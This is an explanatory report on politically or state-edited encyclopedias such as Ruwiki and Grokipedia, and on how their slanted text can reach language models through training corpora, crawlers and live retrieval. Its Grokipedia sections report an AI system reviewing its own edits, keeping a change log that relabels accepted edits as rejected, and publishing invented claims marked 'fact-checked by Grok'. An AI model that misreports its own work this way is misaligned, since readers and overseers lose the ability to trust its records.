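# Ideologically edited encyclopedias and their effect on language models

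## What the alternative encyclopedias are and how language models use them

Wikipedia is an online encyclopedia that volunteers write and maintain. Its English edition has more than seven million articles, which anyone may copy. Developers of large language models (the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) have long used these articles as training material. An alternative encyclopedia is a general reference work set up as a rival to Wikipedia. Its editorial line differs from Wikipedia's and may be political, religious or set by a government.

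Chatbots draw on reference works both in training and when they search the web, so an encyclopedia with few readers can still affect the answers many people get. Whether it does depends on what kind of text it contains, how much of it there is, and how it reaches a model.

The makers of alternative encyclopedias have produced articles in three ways. Some wrote them from scratch to suit a viewpoint they openly declare. Others copied Wikipedia's articles and changed them, creating a separate version called a fork. Since 2025, one company has used a language model to write its articles.

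### Written to a declared viewpoint

Andrew Schlafly, an American attorney, founded Conservapedia in November 2006 and still owns it. He had been an early Wikipedia enthusiast, but lost patience when other editors kept reverting his changes to an article about Kansas hearings on teaching evolution. Conservapedia's volunteers write from a conservative and fundamentalist Christian position. Schlafly argues that no encyclopedia can be neutral, so an encyclopedia should take a viewpoint and tell readers which one. He hoped that American teachers would adopt the site as a general resource.

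In October 2026 Conservapedia had about 59,300 articles and 20 active registered users. Its copyright terms let others reuse the text with or without credit, but they forbid "unauthorized mirroring" and allow permission to be withdrawn in rare cases. This makes the legal position less clear than it would be under a standard open licence.

RationalWiki came out of a quarrel on Conservapedia. In April 2007 Peter Lipson, a doctor, tried to edit Conservapedia's breast cancer article to include evidence against the claim that abortion raises the risk of the disease. Administrators questioned his credentials and blocked him, and he and several other contributors left to start their own site. The first purpose they listed on RationalWiki's front page was "analyzing and refuting pseudoscience and the anti-science movement". The site's outlook is sceptical, secular and progressive, and its tone is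 often satirical.

The RationalMedia Foundation described itself as RationalWiki's owner and operator in *RMF's Role in RationalWiki* (2011). According to the wiki, the foundation runs the infrastructure and does not govern the content. But when people the wiki had covered sued for defamation in April 2025, the foundation settled by agreeing to delete the articles about them. In March 2026 the site had more than 8,000 articles and 314 active users, and its text carries an open Creative Commons licence. RationalWiki was never mainly a rival to Wikipedia, so it fits the definition loosely. It is still useful to researchers because volunteers wrote it on the same wiki software as Conservapedia and with roughly the opposite slant.

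### Copied from Wikipedia and changed

Wikipedia's Creative Commons Attribution-ShareAlike licence makes forks lawful. It lets anyone copy and adapt a work, even for profit, if they credit the original creator and allow others to do the same with the new version (Fortune, 2025). A fork therefore starts nearly as large as Wikipedia, with almost all of its text copied from there, and its editors then change the pages they care about.

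Theodore Beale, a far-right American writer and publisher who uses the name Vox Day, launched Infogalactic in October 2016 from a copy of the English Wikipedia, which then had more than five million articles. He promised software that would let readers choose which perspective a page presented. Few volunteers joined, the site has long been nearly dormant, and most of its pages kept Wikipedia's 2016 wording.

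Vladimir Medeyko, who had led the Russian association of Wikipedia's supporters, announced Ruwiki in 2023 and began with the Russian Wikipedia's roughly 1.9 million articles. Ruwiki is still active, and its stated aim is to comply with Russian law and have experts check its articles. Since March 2022, it has been a crime in Russia to spread what the state regards as false information about its armed forces, so compliance alone restricts how articles can describe the war in Ukraine.

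Qiuwen Baike began with a dispute inside the Chinese Wikipedia. In September 2021 the Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that hosts Wikipedia, banned seven users connected with a group of editors in mainland China and removed others' administrator powers, citing the safety of volunteers. Members of the group later built their own encyclopedia from the Chinese Wikipedia, which has more than a million articles. They edit their version to comply with Chinese law, and it is also still running. The share-alike condition covers everything these forks took from Wikipedia, including the articles they have since rewritten.

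Baidu Baike is subject to the same law as Qiuwen Baike, but it is not a fork. The search company Baidu opened it in April 2006, while the Chinese authorities were blocking Wikipedia, and described it as a platform for knowledge in Chinese across every field. Registered users write the entries. Baidu reviews each edit before it appears and applies the state's rules at that stage, because Chinese regulations hold the company responsible for prohibited content. Baidu Baike has more than 25 million entries, over three times as many as the English Wikipedia, and Baidu does not offer the text under an open licence. Most entries cover subjects on which no government has an official position. For the remaining subjects, a developer who wants a large Chinese encyclopedia for training has few alternatives of comparable size.

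### Grokipedia

Schlafly, Beale and Elon Musk all complain that Wikipedia's active editors and administrators lean left and use the site's rules to keep out conservative views and sources. Schlafly told an interviewer in 2007 that other editors had removed his factual edits within 60 seconds. Musk has called Wikipedia an "extension of legacy media propaganda". How far Wikipedia leans left is disputed, and even if the complaint is partly true, that does not make any of the replacements more accurate.

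Musk responded with an encyclopedia written by Grok, the language model and chatbot made by his AI company xAI. At a conference in September 2025, Musk talked about how Grok drew on Wikipedia and other sources, and the investor David Sacks, an adviser to the White House, suggested publishing the result as an encyclopedia. Musk announced Grokipedia soon afterwards. He said its goal was "the truth, the whole truth and nothing but the truth", and delayed the launch to remove what he considered propaganda from the first version. xAI's successor, SpaceXAI, now operates the site.

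The site opened on 27 October 2025 as version 0.1. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reported at the time that it had 885,279 articles. Fortune quoted Musk as saying that Grok works through a source such as a Wikipedia page, decides "what is true, partially true or false, or missing", and then rewrites the page accordingly. Four days after the launch, Musk said that his team had told Grok to go through Wikipedia's top million articles and change them, according to the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact.

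Grokipedia is therefore partly a fork of Wikipedia. *What did Elon change?* (2025), which compares the two encyclopedias' texts, found Wikipedia's Creative Commons licence on 56% of the Grokipedia articles in its sample. The remaining articles fall under xAI's own terms, which also cover the chatbot's output. The licence notice is a rough guide to where a page came from, and it is useful for tracing the text through training data if it is copied along with the text.

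Readers cannot edit the articles. They suggest changes through a form, and Grok approves or rejects them. In the first months, the median wait for a decision was about three minutes. Grok also submitted its own suggestions, which it then reviewed. CJR's *Grok Is Now Editing Itself* (2026), which presented an analysis from the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University, reported that Grok had become the main source of suggestions by February 2026. The encyclopedia grew to about 5.6 million articles by early 2026 and to more than six million by the summer.

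DiResta and Robertson (2026) found no change to any Grokipedia article after 24 April 2026. Their analysis, *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn't Tell Anyone*, appeared in the legal and security publication Lawfare. They had noticed suggested edits that were still "in review" after more than six weeks. They first wondered whether Grok was avoiding sensitive subjects, so they submitted a plain fact, that the rocket company SpaceX had sold shares to the public in June. Other users had already requested the same edit, and some of their requests had been waiting since the day after the sale.

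To see how far the halt extended, they used the site's search box to list more than 300,000 of its most viewed pages. Of these, 34,519 had suggested edits, 225,496 in total. Grok had not decided on any of them in the previous three months, and 13,002 were unresolved. Factual updates made up 97% of submissions, and Grok had accepted about three quarters of them before the halt, so a flood of spam does not explain it.

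Grok could still have been changing articles unprompted while the queue was frozen, so DiResta and Robertson compared archived copies of about 480 pages from before and after 24 April. The body text was unchanged in every one. In a random sample of that size from the whole site, finding no changes would mean that very probably fewer than one article in 160 had changed. This sample was not random, because web archives save well-known pages more often, but those pages are also the most likely to need updating. DiResta had earlier criticised Grokipedia's article about her, but anyone can check the counts and archived pages behind the finding.

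The same analysis found that Grok had apparently rewritten Grokipedia in bulk on 14 March 2026. The software ties each suggested edit to a passage, and when the passages vanished it relabelled many accepted edits as rejected, even where the article had included their content. On the page about the actress Prunella Scales, nine of ten accepted edits are now wrongly labelled as rejected. The site's own log is therefore unreliable, and anyone who wants to know what an article contained on a given date has to find an archived copy.

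Updates resumed in late September 2026. Monakhova's *Grok снова начал проверять статьи в ИИ-энциклопедии Илона Маска* ("Grok has started checking articles again in Elon Musk's AI encyclopedia") reported on 30 September that Grok had already checked the pages on Barack Obama and Musk. Version 0.3 came out the same day. The site has modest direct readership for its size. Similarweb, a traffic analysis company, estimated that it had 6.7 million visits in June 2026 and ranked it 11,022nd among the world's websites.

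### How a page gets into an answer

A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers that a program uses to predict text. Developers set those numbers in stages.

Pretraining is the first and longest stage. The developers gather a corpus, the text on which the model will train, and split it into tokens. A token is a unit of text that averages about three quarters of an English word, so a 1,500-word article is about 2,000 tokens. The training program gives the model a stretch of text, and the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The program then calculates a penalty of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that did come next. The penalty is about 0.7 if p is one half and 4.6 if p is one in a hundred. The program slightly adjusts the numbers that make up the model to reduce the penalty, and repeats the process over trillions of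 tokens.

This procedure does not check whether a sentence is true. Suppose a corpus contains the same opening words a thousand times, followed by "invasion" in 900 copies and "operation" in 100. The model's average penalty is lowest when it gives "invasion" a probability of 90% and "operation" 10%. The model's probabilities therefore reflect how often writers use each word, and a slanted encyclopedia can shift them by adding copies that use the word it prefers.

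That example leaves out context. A real model also uses all the earlier text on a page, so it can learn to continue a page written like Ruwiki differently from one written like Wikipedia. The effect of slanted text may then go unnoticed for years, appearing only when a user writes in a similar style. Only experiments can show whether it also affects ordinary answers.

Most of the text in a typical corpus comes from the web, and most open corpora start from Common Crawl, a free public archive of web pages. A non-profit of the same name runs a program that follows links from page to page and saves what it finds. It releases a new collection every month or two, each with billions of pages. Developers download these collections, discard most of the pages as junk or duplicates, and train on the rest. An encyclopedia's pages can therefore end up in the training data without anyone choosing that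 encyclopedia.

Any one small site makes up a tiny share of a large training corpus. If Conservapedia's articles averaged 1,000 tokens, they would total about 59 million tokens, and a corpus of ten trillion tokens is about 170,000 times larger. Grokipedia has about a hundred times as many articles as Conservapedia, but a model whose corpus ends before 27 October 2025 cannot have trained on it. Conservapedia has been on the web for as long as Common Crawl has existed.

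A pretrained model continues text but does not yet answer questions reliably. Later stages of training, together called post-training, turn it into an assistant. Developers show it examples of good answers, have people or other models compare its attempts, and adjust it towards the ones that score better. They also train it to follow rules about tone, contested subjects and refusals. Post-training can hide the effects of pretraining. A model may have been trained on many pages against evolution and be able to repeat their arguments on request, yet still give the standard scientific account when someone asks how old the Earth is. An odd answer on a political subject is also hard to trace, because it could come from the pretraining corpus or from the developers' later choices.

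Retrieval, unlike pretraining, does not change the model's numerical parameters. When a user asks a question, the chatbot may send a query to a search engine and open a few of the results. The software gives the model the text of those pages along with the question, and the model uses both to write an answer, usually with links to the pages. The model can therefore consult the text directly instead of relying only on what it imperfectly retained from pretraining.

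An encyclopedia page can affect a chatbot's answer because it was in the model's training text or because the chatbot looked it up. In training, the page is one of many texts on its subject, and users can't see its influence, if any. In retrieval, a single page can be enough to shape the answer, especially on an obscure subject where the search engine finds little else, but the link shows where the claim came from. Chatbots have cited Grokipedia this way since soon after its launch. A search company can drop a site from its results within days, but a developer has no quick and certain way to remove a site's influence from a model that has already been trained.

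Grokipedia's halt shows the difference in timing between reading a page live and training on a saved copy. A chatbot that opened Grokipedia's SpaceX page in July 2026 would have found no proper account of the June share sale, but could get a corrected page as soon as Grok updated it. Saved copies don't change when the page does. A crawl from February 2026 has the wording from before the March rewrite and a crawl from May has the later wording, so a developer who combines several crawls may train on both.

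## How the rewritten articles differ from Wikipedia

Editors can change an encyclopedia's political line by leaving out articles, adding or deleting passages, changing evaluative wording, or replacing sources. They often do several in the same article. Software can easily list missing articles and swapped links, but a single loaded adjective is hard to find among millions of articles.

Omissions are the easiest difference to count. *Characterizing Knowledge Manipulation in a Russian Wikipedia Fork* (Trokhymovych, Kosovan and colleagues, 2025) found that 17,745 of the articles on the Russian Wikipedia in June 2023 were unavailable on Ruwiki, which had either deleted them or restricted access. An unusually large share of the missing pages concerned the United States. But omissions don't always indicate a slant. Grokipedia launched with about 12% as many articles as the English Wikipedia, and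 readership explains most of the selection. *Wikipedia and Grokipedia* (Hadad, Loru and colleagues, 2026) estimated that, other things being equal, a page with few Wikipedia views had a 0.5% chance of inclusion and a page with very many views had an 83% chance.

Deleting a few words can remove the explanation for a fact. Ruwiki's article on the Russian politician Vladimir Samokish lists the governments that have sanctioned him, as Wikipedia's does, but Ruwiki's editors cut the opening words "Due to Russia's invasion of Ukraine". Additions can also change an article. Wikipedia's introduction about Keir Starmer, who was British prime minister when Grokipedia opened, gave the dates of his time as Director of Public Prosecutions. *What did Elon change?* reported that Grok added criticism of low prosecution rates for child sexual exploitation and of the handling of complaints against the broadcaster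 Jimmy Savile. Even if every added detail is accurate, someone who reads only the introduction will get a different impression of Starmer.

A rewritten article can change Wikipedia's wording while keeping the same facts. *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (Koch and Posztos, 2026) compares a sentence from each encyclopedia about Mike DeWine, the Republican governor of Ohio, who signed a law in 2019 banning abortion once a heartbeat can be detected. Wikipedia's sentence reports the signing. Grokipedia's begins "A longstanding pro-life advocate" and then gives much the same information. Koch and Posztos used a classifier, a program trained to sort political text, to estimate the probability that the author of each sentence supports conservatives. The estimate was almost zero for Wikipedia's sentence and almost one for Grokipedia's.

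Ruwiki's editors also replaced sources. They most often added links to the Russian government and to the administrations of occupied territories, and most often removed links to Ukrainian government sites. Grokipedia sometimes cites Grok itself. *What did Elon change?* counted 1,050 links to conversations between Grok and users of Musk's social network X. One of these conversations, cited for a sentence about former Belgian prime minister Guy Verhofstadt, begins with a user asking Grok to "dig up some dirt" on him.

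### Ruwiki's edits

Ruwiki and Wikipedia run on the same software, which keeps every past version of a page. This let Trokhymovych and colleagues check whether the latest Ruwiki version of each article appeared in the Russian Wikipedia's history. If it did not, Ruwiki's editors had changed the article. Comparing it with the last version the two sites shared showed what those editors had changed, separate from Wikipedia's later edits.

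The researchers collected data on 1,925,452 articles between May and September 2023. More than 97% were exact copies. Ruwiki's editors had changed 33,664 articles, or 1.75%, and in nearly half of those they had changed only references, tags, images or formatting.

The changed pages were popular, drawing 14.2% of the Russian Wikipedia's page views. Wikipedia's editors had undone each other's work on them almost twice as often as on the unchanged pages. Ruwiki's editors changed 77.5% of the articles connected with both Russia and Ukraine. They made 53% of their edits during weekday working hours, compared with 40% on the Russian Wikipedia, which may mean many of them were paid.

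The researchers classified the changes by having GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model, summarise each article's differences in at most 40 words. An algorithm sorted the summaries into eight groups by similarity of meaning, and the model read 20 examples from each group and named it. The model then checked the summaries against the group descriptions and judged that 78% fitted. The researchers had it reassign the rest, with "other" as an extra option, and the figure rose to 92%.

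| Type of change on Ruwiki | Share of classified articles |
|---|---|
| Places in occupied Ukraine reassigned to Russia | 24.2% |
| Templates, old references and geographical categories updated | 18.2% |
| Tags for location, cultural topics and age limits | 11.8% |
| Different terms for the war in Ukraine | 11.2% |
| Notices advising editors to be cautious removed | 10.4% |
| Descriptions of sanctions altered | 8.2% |
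| Tags for Russian law on medicines | 5.3% |
| LGBT rights and history | 0.5% |
| Other | 10.2% |

About 44% of the 30,599 classified articles have changes to territory, war terms or sanctions. That is roughly 13,400 articles, or 0.7% of the encyclopedia. In a typical territorial edit, Ruwiki's editors changed the location of Zburevsky Kut, a lake in the Dnipro delta, from "Kherson region, Ukraine" to "Kherson region of Russia". Much of the remainder is routine maintenance, such as correcting the broadcast time of a television quiz. The count of changed pages therefore overstates the extent of political editing in Ruwiki, but page views show that the political edits are on subjects many people look up.

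The shares in the table are approximate, because one model wrote the summaries, named the groups and judged the fit. The researchers also worked from Wikipedia's list of titles, so they missed any articles that Ruwiki's editors had written from scratch. Their data end about three months after the site's launch, and Ruwiki's editors have had three years since then to make changes.

### How much of Grokipedia's text is new

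Grokipedia does not run on Wikipedia's software and has no comparable page histories, so researchers have to compare finished texts. For *What did Elon change?*, Harold Triedman and Alexios Mantzarlis downloaded 883,858 articles, 99.8% of the site, in the three days after its launch. They matched the articles by title with Wikipedia's text of 28 October 2025 and split both versions into overlapping 250-token passages.

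A model then turned each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. To compare two lists *a* and *b*, the researchers used cosine similarity:

cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

The top line multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results, and the bottom line removes the effect of their lengths. The score is 1 if the lists point in the same direction and close to 0 if they have nothing in common. The average score was 0.90 for the 56% of articles that carried Wikipedia's licence notice and 0.77 for the rest.

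These scores measure how similar two articles' embeddings are, not what percentage of the words were copied. Two independently written descriptions of the same power station will have fairly similar embeddings because they share a subject. A copied article with one loaded word added will score very close to 1. Embedding similarity can therefore show where Grok rewrote heavily, but not whether the rewriting was political, and it may miss small changes like the one about DeWine.

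Grok rewrote articles on disputed subjects more heavily than others. The 2,056 articles that Wikipedia's editors list as controversial had an average similarity to Wikipedia of 0.73, compared with 0.82 for other articles. Of the controversial articles, 93% had no licence notice, compared with 44% across the whole site. Grok was also more likely to rewrite the articles that Wikipedia rates most highly. Hadad and colleagues found that the number of references on a Wikipedia page best predicted whether Grok would rewrite it, and that recent disputes between editors further raised the chance.

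Hadad and colleagues treated the licence notice as a sign that Grok had left an article unchanged, which is only roughly right. Licensed pages have a public log of Grok's changes, and some unlicensed pages are word-for-word copies of Wikipedia. Grokipedia's unlicensed article on the Mejia Thermal Power Station in India repeats Wikipedia's error "Commissioned on 1996". Anyone who relies on the notice to find Wikipedia's text in a training corpus will miss pages like this.

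Yasseri and Mohammadi (2025), in *How Similar Are Grokipedia and Wikipedia?*, also found two distinct groups of articles using a different method. They took 17,790 matched pairs from Wikipedia's 20,000 most-edited pages and combined measures of shared words, shared phrases, meaning and style into one similarity score. According to the journal version, *Selective divergence between Grokipedia and Wikipedia articles* (2026), 34% of the pairs were highly similar and 66% had diverged. Grokipedia's articles in this sample averaged 7,662 words, compared with 6,280 for Wikipedia's, and their reading level was almost four US school grades higher.

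Both studies describe Grokipedia in its first weeks. By March 2026 it had reached version 0.2, and *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (Vlahos, Bied and De Bie, 2026) found that the articles in its sample had shrunk by more than half.

### Which sources the articles cite

Wikipedia's editors keep a list rating about 880 websites whose reliability they have often discussed. *What did Elon change?* used it to grade the citations in Wikipedia and Grokipedia. Sites rated "generally reliable" received 12.7% of Wikipedia's citations and 7.7% of Grokipedia's. "Generally unreliable" sites received 2.9% and 5.4%, and "blacklisted" sites 0.04% and 0.1%. Blacklisted sites were cited in 0.6% of Wikipedia's articles and 5.5% of Grokipedia's, including 21.7% of Grokipedia's articles on controversial topics.

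This test favours Wikipedia. Its editors wrote the list and use it to decide which citations to keep, so Wikipedia would do better even if the list were arbitrary.

Triedman and Mantzarlis therefore repeated the test with reliability scores from 0 to 1 that other researchers had compiled from several sets of expert ratings. Sites scoring 0.6 or more received 27.4% of Wikipedia's citations and 21.3% of Grokipedia's. Sites scoring below 0.2 made up three times as large a share of citations on Grokipedia as on Wikipedia, but still only 0.03%. They included InfoWars, a conspiracy website that Grokipedia's article "Clinton body count" cites twice without any warning about its reliability.

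The two measures agree, but neither covers most of the websites that the encyclopedias cite. Triedman is a part-time contractor for Wikimedia Enterprise, which supplies Wikipedia's data to companies. He disclosed this in the paper and said he did the research independently. He and Mantzarlis published their copy of Grokipedia and their code, so others can check the counts.

Studies disagree on which encyclopedia has more references. *What did Elon change?* compared articles across the whole site and found almost twice as many citations on Grokipedia as in the matching Wikipedia articles. Yasseri and Mohammadi looked at Wikipedia's most-edited pages and found fewer references on Grokipedia, with 21 per 1,000 words compared to 35 on Wikipedia. The different samples probably explain the disagreement. Wikipedia's most-edited pages are densely referenced after years of attention, while its ordinary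 pages often have few references, so Grok could easily add more.

In *Epistemic Substitution*, Mehdizadeh, Khazaee and Hilbert (2026) asked what kinds of institution the two encyclopedias rely on. In September 2026 they collected 1,000 pairs of heavily edited articles with nearly 600,000 citations. They used a Google model to sort each citation into one of eight types, such as academic work, journalism, government documents and posts by private individuals.

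Journalism made up 43.5% of Wikipedia's citations and 30.9% of Grokipedia's. Academic work made up about 27% of Wikipedia's and 10% of Grokipedia's. The share of citations to charities, campaign groups and think tanks was 2.7 times as large in Grokipedia as in Wikipedia, and the share to posts by private individuals was 4.9 times as large. On history and society, academic sources supplied 36% of the citations in an average Wikipedia article and 14% in its Grokipedia counterpart. These categories describe who published a source and don't measure its quality.

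*What did Elon change?* had seemed to show the reverse, that Grokipedia relied more on academic sources than Wikipedia did. Of the 100 websites that each encyclopedia cited most, 19 of Grokipedia's were academic and only two of Wikipedia's. But the paper classified sources by web address, and Wikipedia's editors often cite scholarly books through Google Books or the Internet Archive. Mehdizadeh and colleagues used the book itself to classify such links, which made up about 10% of Wikipedia's citations. They also studied a later version of Grokipedia and only heavily edited pages, so both results could be correct.

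The sorting of citations by type is reliable for clear cases. A second model agreed with the first on 82% of a test sample of 400 citations. Where the two models disagreed, two human coders agreed with each other only 30% of the time. Small differences between similar types, such as news and opinion, are therefore doubtful, but the gap in academic sources is much larger.

### Political framing

An article's sources give some indication of its politics. Yasseri and Mohammadi used published left-to-right ratings of news outlets and found that Grokipedia's rewritten articles cited outlets further to the right than Wikipedia's articles did, mainly on politics, history and religion. But an article can cite a conservative newspaper to criticise a conservative, so later studies examined the text itself.

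Vlahos and colleagues audited 1,394 pairs of articles about politicians from around the world who had served in government between 2016 and 2023. Claude, Grok, DeepSeek and a Mistral model each read one article at a time and rated its bias from −2 (strongly against the politician) to +2 (strongly in favour). The researchers compared these ratings with experts' scores for the politicians' parties on nine dimensions, including economic policy, immigration and LGBT equality.

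The judges found bias in 39% of their ratings of Grokipedia's articles and 29.7% of their ratings of Wikipedia's. In both encyclopedias, the bias was more often favourable than hostile. Every judge, including Grok, rated Wikipedia neutral more often than Grokipedia. The gap was smallest for Grok, at 4.4 percentage points, and was 19.5 points for Claude.

Grokipedia's articles were more favourable to politicians from economically right-wing parties. With the other eight dimensions held constant, ratings were 0.22 points higher for each standard deviation a party was further right. Wikipedia's articles showed no clear pattern on economics. For each standard deviation a party was more supportive of LGBT equality, ratings were 0.08 points higher on Wikipedia and 0.10 points lower on Grokipedia. These effects are modest on a scale four points wide, but they show a slant in each encyclopedia.

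The judges' definition of neutrality was modelled on Wikipedia's own policy, which might have biased the result. When the researchers removed the definition and repeated the test on 100 pairs, 86% of the ratings stayed the same. A harder problem is that they did not compare the ratings with those of human readers, and the models differed greatly in strictness: Claude rated 25% of articles neutral and DeepSeek 87%. The test is therefore better evidence of which encyclopedia is more neutral than of how much they differ.

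Koch and Posztos compared biographies on Grokipedia and Wikipedia, focusing on American politicians. For each sentence, their classifier estimated the probability that the author supports conservatives and the probability that the author supports liberals. They defined an article's lean as the average of the first probability minus the average of the second. In February 2026, Grokipedia's biography leaned further right than Wikipedia's for 89% of 572 Republicans, by 0.126 on average. For 590 Democrats, the average difference was 0.001. Across all 98,013 biographies they could match, most of them not of American politicians, it was 0.002.

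The result for Democrats hides two changes that cancel out. Their Grokipedia biographies contained more language that the classifier associated with liberal authors, and also more that it associated with conservative ones. To see which politicians moved in which direction, Koch and Posztos used voting records from Congress, which place members on a scale from about −1 for the most liberal to 1 for the most conservative. In November 2026, the difference between the encyclopedias followed this line:

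Grokipedia's lean − Wikipedia's lean = 0.067 + 0.227 × voting score

By this formula, a biography moves left only if the politician's score is below about −0.3. Biographies of moderates move slightly right, and those of strong conservatives move furthest right. The researchers found no clear sign that Grokipedia gave special treatment to Republicans in races where Musk's political action committee had spent at least $100,000. They suggest that Grok may write about each politician in the voice of that politician's supporters.

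Koch and Posztos acknowledge that the classifier cannot reliably tell an author who shares a politician's views from one who only describes them at length. Some of the widening may therefore come from Grok's fuller accounts of what politicians believe. Article length alone does not explain the widening, because the pattern also held among the pairs closest in length.

Their results seem to conflict with the audit's, but both can be true of the same article. One study found that Grokipedia's articles are less favourable to socially liberal politicians, and the other that they describe the most liberal ones in more liberal terms. Grokipedia's introduction to Pramila Jayapal, a Democratic congresswoman from Seattle, describes her work for immigrants' health and human rights in more detail than Wikipedia's, then covers her "notable controversies" over Israel. The samples also differ, since the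 audit covered politicians from many countries.

Hadad and colleagues found less change overall. They started with 395 widely read pages on US politics, international politics and conspiracy theories. A language model marked sentences that praised or dwelt on conflict in the introductions long enough to analyse. Pages with a lot of either on Wikipedia tended to have a lot of it on Grokipedia too. The correlations were 0.65 for international politics and between 0.4 and 0.55 for the other two subjects, where 1 would mean the pages ranked in exactly the same order. The exceptions were mostly in US politics. Grokipedia's pages on Donald Trump, Marco Rubio, Pete Hegseth and several of their allies had more praise and less conflict than Wikipedia's, and its page on the conspiracy broadcaster Alex Jones had more praise.

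All these comparisons measure Grokipedia's distance from Wikipedia, not from the political centre. If Wikipedia leans left, a move to the right could make an article more balanced. Vlahos and colleagues describe a study by Eibl and colleagues that tested this possibility on six pairs of articles. It found that both encyclopedias mostly framed their subjects in left-leaning ways, though Grokipedia was modestly but consistently to the right of Wikipedia. Vlahos and colleagues also cite a 2024 report by David Rozado for the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, which found that Wikipedia used somewhat more negative language about right-of-centre public figures than about left-of-centre ones.

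Six pairs are too few to establish either encyclopedia's political leaning. A classifier's midpoint also depends on the examples it was trained on, so the finding that both lean left is weaker than the finding that one is to the right of the other. The audit is less affected by this problem because its judges looked for bias in either direction. They found fewer neutral articles on Grokipedia than on Wikipedia, when they should have found more if Grok had simply removed a left-wing slant.

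### Errors and improvements

None of these large comparisons checked whether the articles were true. The evidence on accuracy comes from people who examined a few pages closely, often pages about themselves.

In *Elon Musk’s Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*, Bill Adair (2026), who founded PolitiFact and teaches journalism at Duke University, reviewed two Grokipedia articles that described his life. One merged his life with that of a baseball player and manager of the same name who died in 2002. The other was about the right man but contained 32 errors, seven of which he judged to be pure invention. It was 5,600 words long and explained PolitiFact's rating scale eight times. Both articles were labeled "fact-checked by Grok".

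Wikipedia's article on Adair was 700 words long, and he found no errors in it. But he thought it gave space to trivial events, underplayed larger ones and contained no criticism of his work. He concluded that Grok is good at finding details in obscure parts of the web, and that Wikipedia's editors could use AI this way to add context and balance.

Other reviewers also found strengths in Grokipedia. DiResta and Robertson, who documented the halt in updates, noted that many of its articles are thorough and well structured. *What did Elon change?* preferred its account of the Canadian actress Ellen David's career, because Wikipedia's was one very long sentence listing her films. In *Grokipedia*, an early review of the site, Larry Sanger, a co-founder of Wikipedia and now one of its critics, called the writing readable but bland and traced several inaccuracies to Grok's uncritical use of poor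 sources.

Bad sources can introduce damaging false claims into a biography. DiResta wrote in *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities* that Grokipedia's first entry about her accused her team at Stanford University of censoring 22 million tweets during the 2020 election. The accusation was false and came from a hostile commentator. In other cases, the cited source does not support the text. PolitiFact found that Grok had copied Wikipedia's article on the Canadian singer Feist and added that her father died in May 2021. It cited a 2017 list of the best Canadian indie rock songs.

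Copying can also make a correct article harder to verify. PolitiFact found that Grokipedia's article about the day Monday matched 96% of Wikipedia's text but had none of Wikipedia's 22 references. PolitiFact also listed a statement about the order of the Nobel Prize ceremony as a Grokipedia error, but withdrew the example three weeks later because Grokipedia had been right.

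## How their pages get into training data

A rewritten article can affect a model's pretraining only if someone copies it into a corpus. Most copies come from crawlers, programs like Common Crawl's. Volunteers and researchers also post whole encyclopedias as downloadable files, and people quote or republish articles on other sites. An encyclopedia's owner can ask crawler operators not to copy the site, but has little control over copies that others have already made.

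### Common Crawl and company crawlers

Common Crawl's program, CCBot, cannot save the whole web. According to Common Crawl, two scores based on links guide what it saves. Harmonic centrality adds up 1/*d* for every other site, where *d* is the fewest links a reader would have to follow to get from that site to the one being scored. A site that links to it directly adds 1, and a site two links away adds one half. PageRank gives more weight to links from sites that many others link to.

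Neither score depends on the content of a page. A blogger who links to Conservapedia to mock it raises its scores as much as one who recommends it. Common Crawl deliberately leaves in material such as hate speech because some researchers want to study it, so it has no reason to exclude an encyclopedia for being slanted. But a site with few incoming links will probably have few pages in any one crawl. The Mozilla Foundation warns that Common Crawl is not the entire web or a representative sample of it.

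Each crawl selects different pages, so later crawls can include pages that an earlier one missed. Common Crawl counts 2.16 billion pages in its October 2026 crawl, while *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) puts the full archive at more than 300 billion. A developer who combines dozens of crawls will get much more of a site than one who uses a single month.

Large AI companies also run their own crawlers. OpenAI's GPTBot and Anthropic's ClaudeBot collect pages for training, and separate programs such as ChatGPT-User open pages when a user asks a question. Companies rarely reveal which sites their training data came from. Experts told The Washington Post (2023) that many companies keep no record of what their training data contains, not even a private one, because they might discover copyrighted work or people's personal details in it. For most leading chatbots, outsiders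 therefore cannot look up whether the training data included Conservapedia or Ruwiki.

A site's owner can tell crawlers which pages to leave alone in a public file called robots.txt, but compliance is voluntary. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) cites two studies which found that the crawlers of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl obeyed these files.

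PPC Land's *xAI launches Grokipedia with 885,279 articles as Wikipedia alternative* (2025) reported that Grokipedia opened with a robots.txt file that barred eight crawlers from the whole site, including CCBot, GPTBot and ClaudeBot. The file also contained the signals "search=yes" and "ai-train=no", but did not specify whether chatbots could use the pages in live answers. PPC Land interpreted the rules as an attempt to stop competitors from training on Grokipedia's text. But markers in the file show that Cloudflare, a company that delivers and protects web traffic, managed this part of it, so xAI may simply have switched on a standard setting.

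If those rules have stayed in force and CCBot has obeyed them, Common Crawl has no pages taken directly from Grokipedia. The text could still reach OpenAI indirectly, because ChatGPT-User was not one of the eight barred crawlers. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti note that a company may train on its users' conversations, which can contain text from pages the chatbot opened while answering.

There appears to be no published account of the crawler rules at Conservapedia, Infogalactic, RationalWiki or Ruwiki.

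### Which news sites block crawlers

Researchers know much more about news sites. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti collected the robots.txt files of 3,668 news outlets and compared them with ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that grades outlets on accuracy and political leaning. Of the outlets rated high for factual reporting, 55.4% blocked GPTBot, compared with 8.4% of those rated mixed and 3.7% of those rated low. Among politically neutral outlets, 58% blocked it, compared with 19.6% of left-leaning and 4.1% of right-leaning ones.

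The ratings are one website's judgement, but the researchers found a similar pattern with a different measure. They used earlier data to classify about 15,200 sites of all kinds by whether registered Democrats or Republicans had shared links to them on Twitter. GPTBot was blocked by 18.5% of the sites that both parties shared, compared with 7.3% of those shared mostly by Democrats and 7.0% of those shared mostly by Republicans. This gap is recent. In September 2022, before most publishers were thinking about AI, 2.6% of the sites shared by both parties and 3.0% of those shared mostly by one party blocked Common Crawl's crawler.

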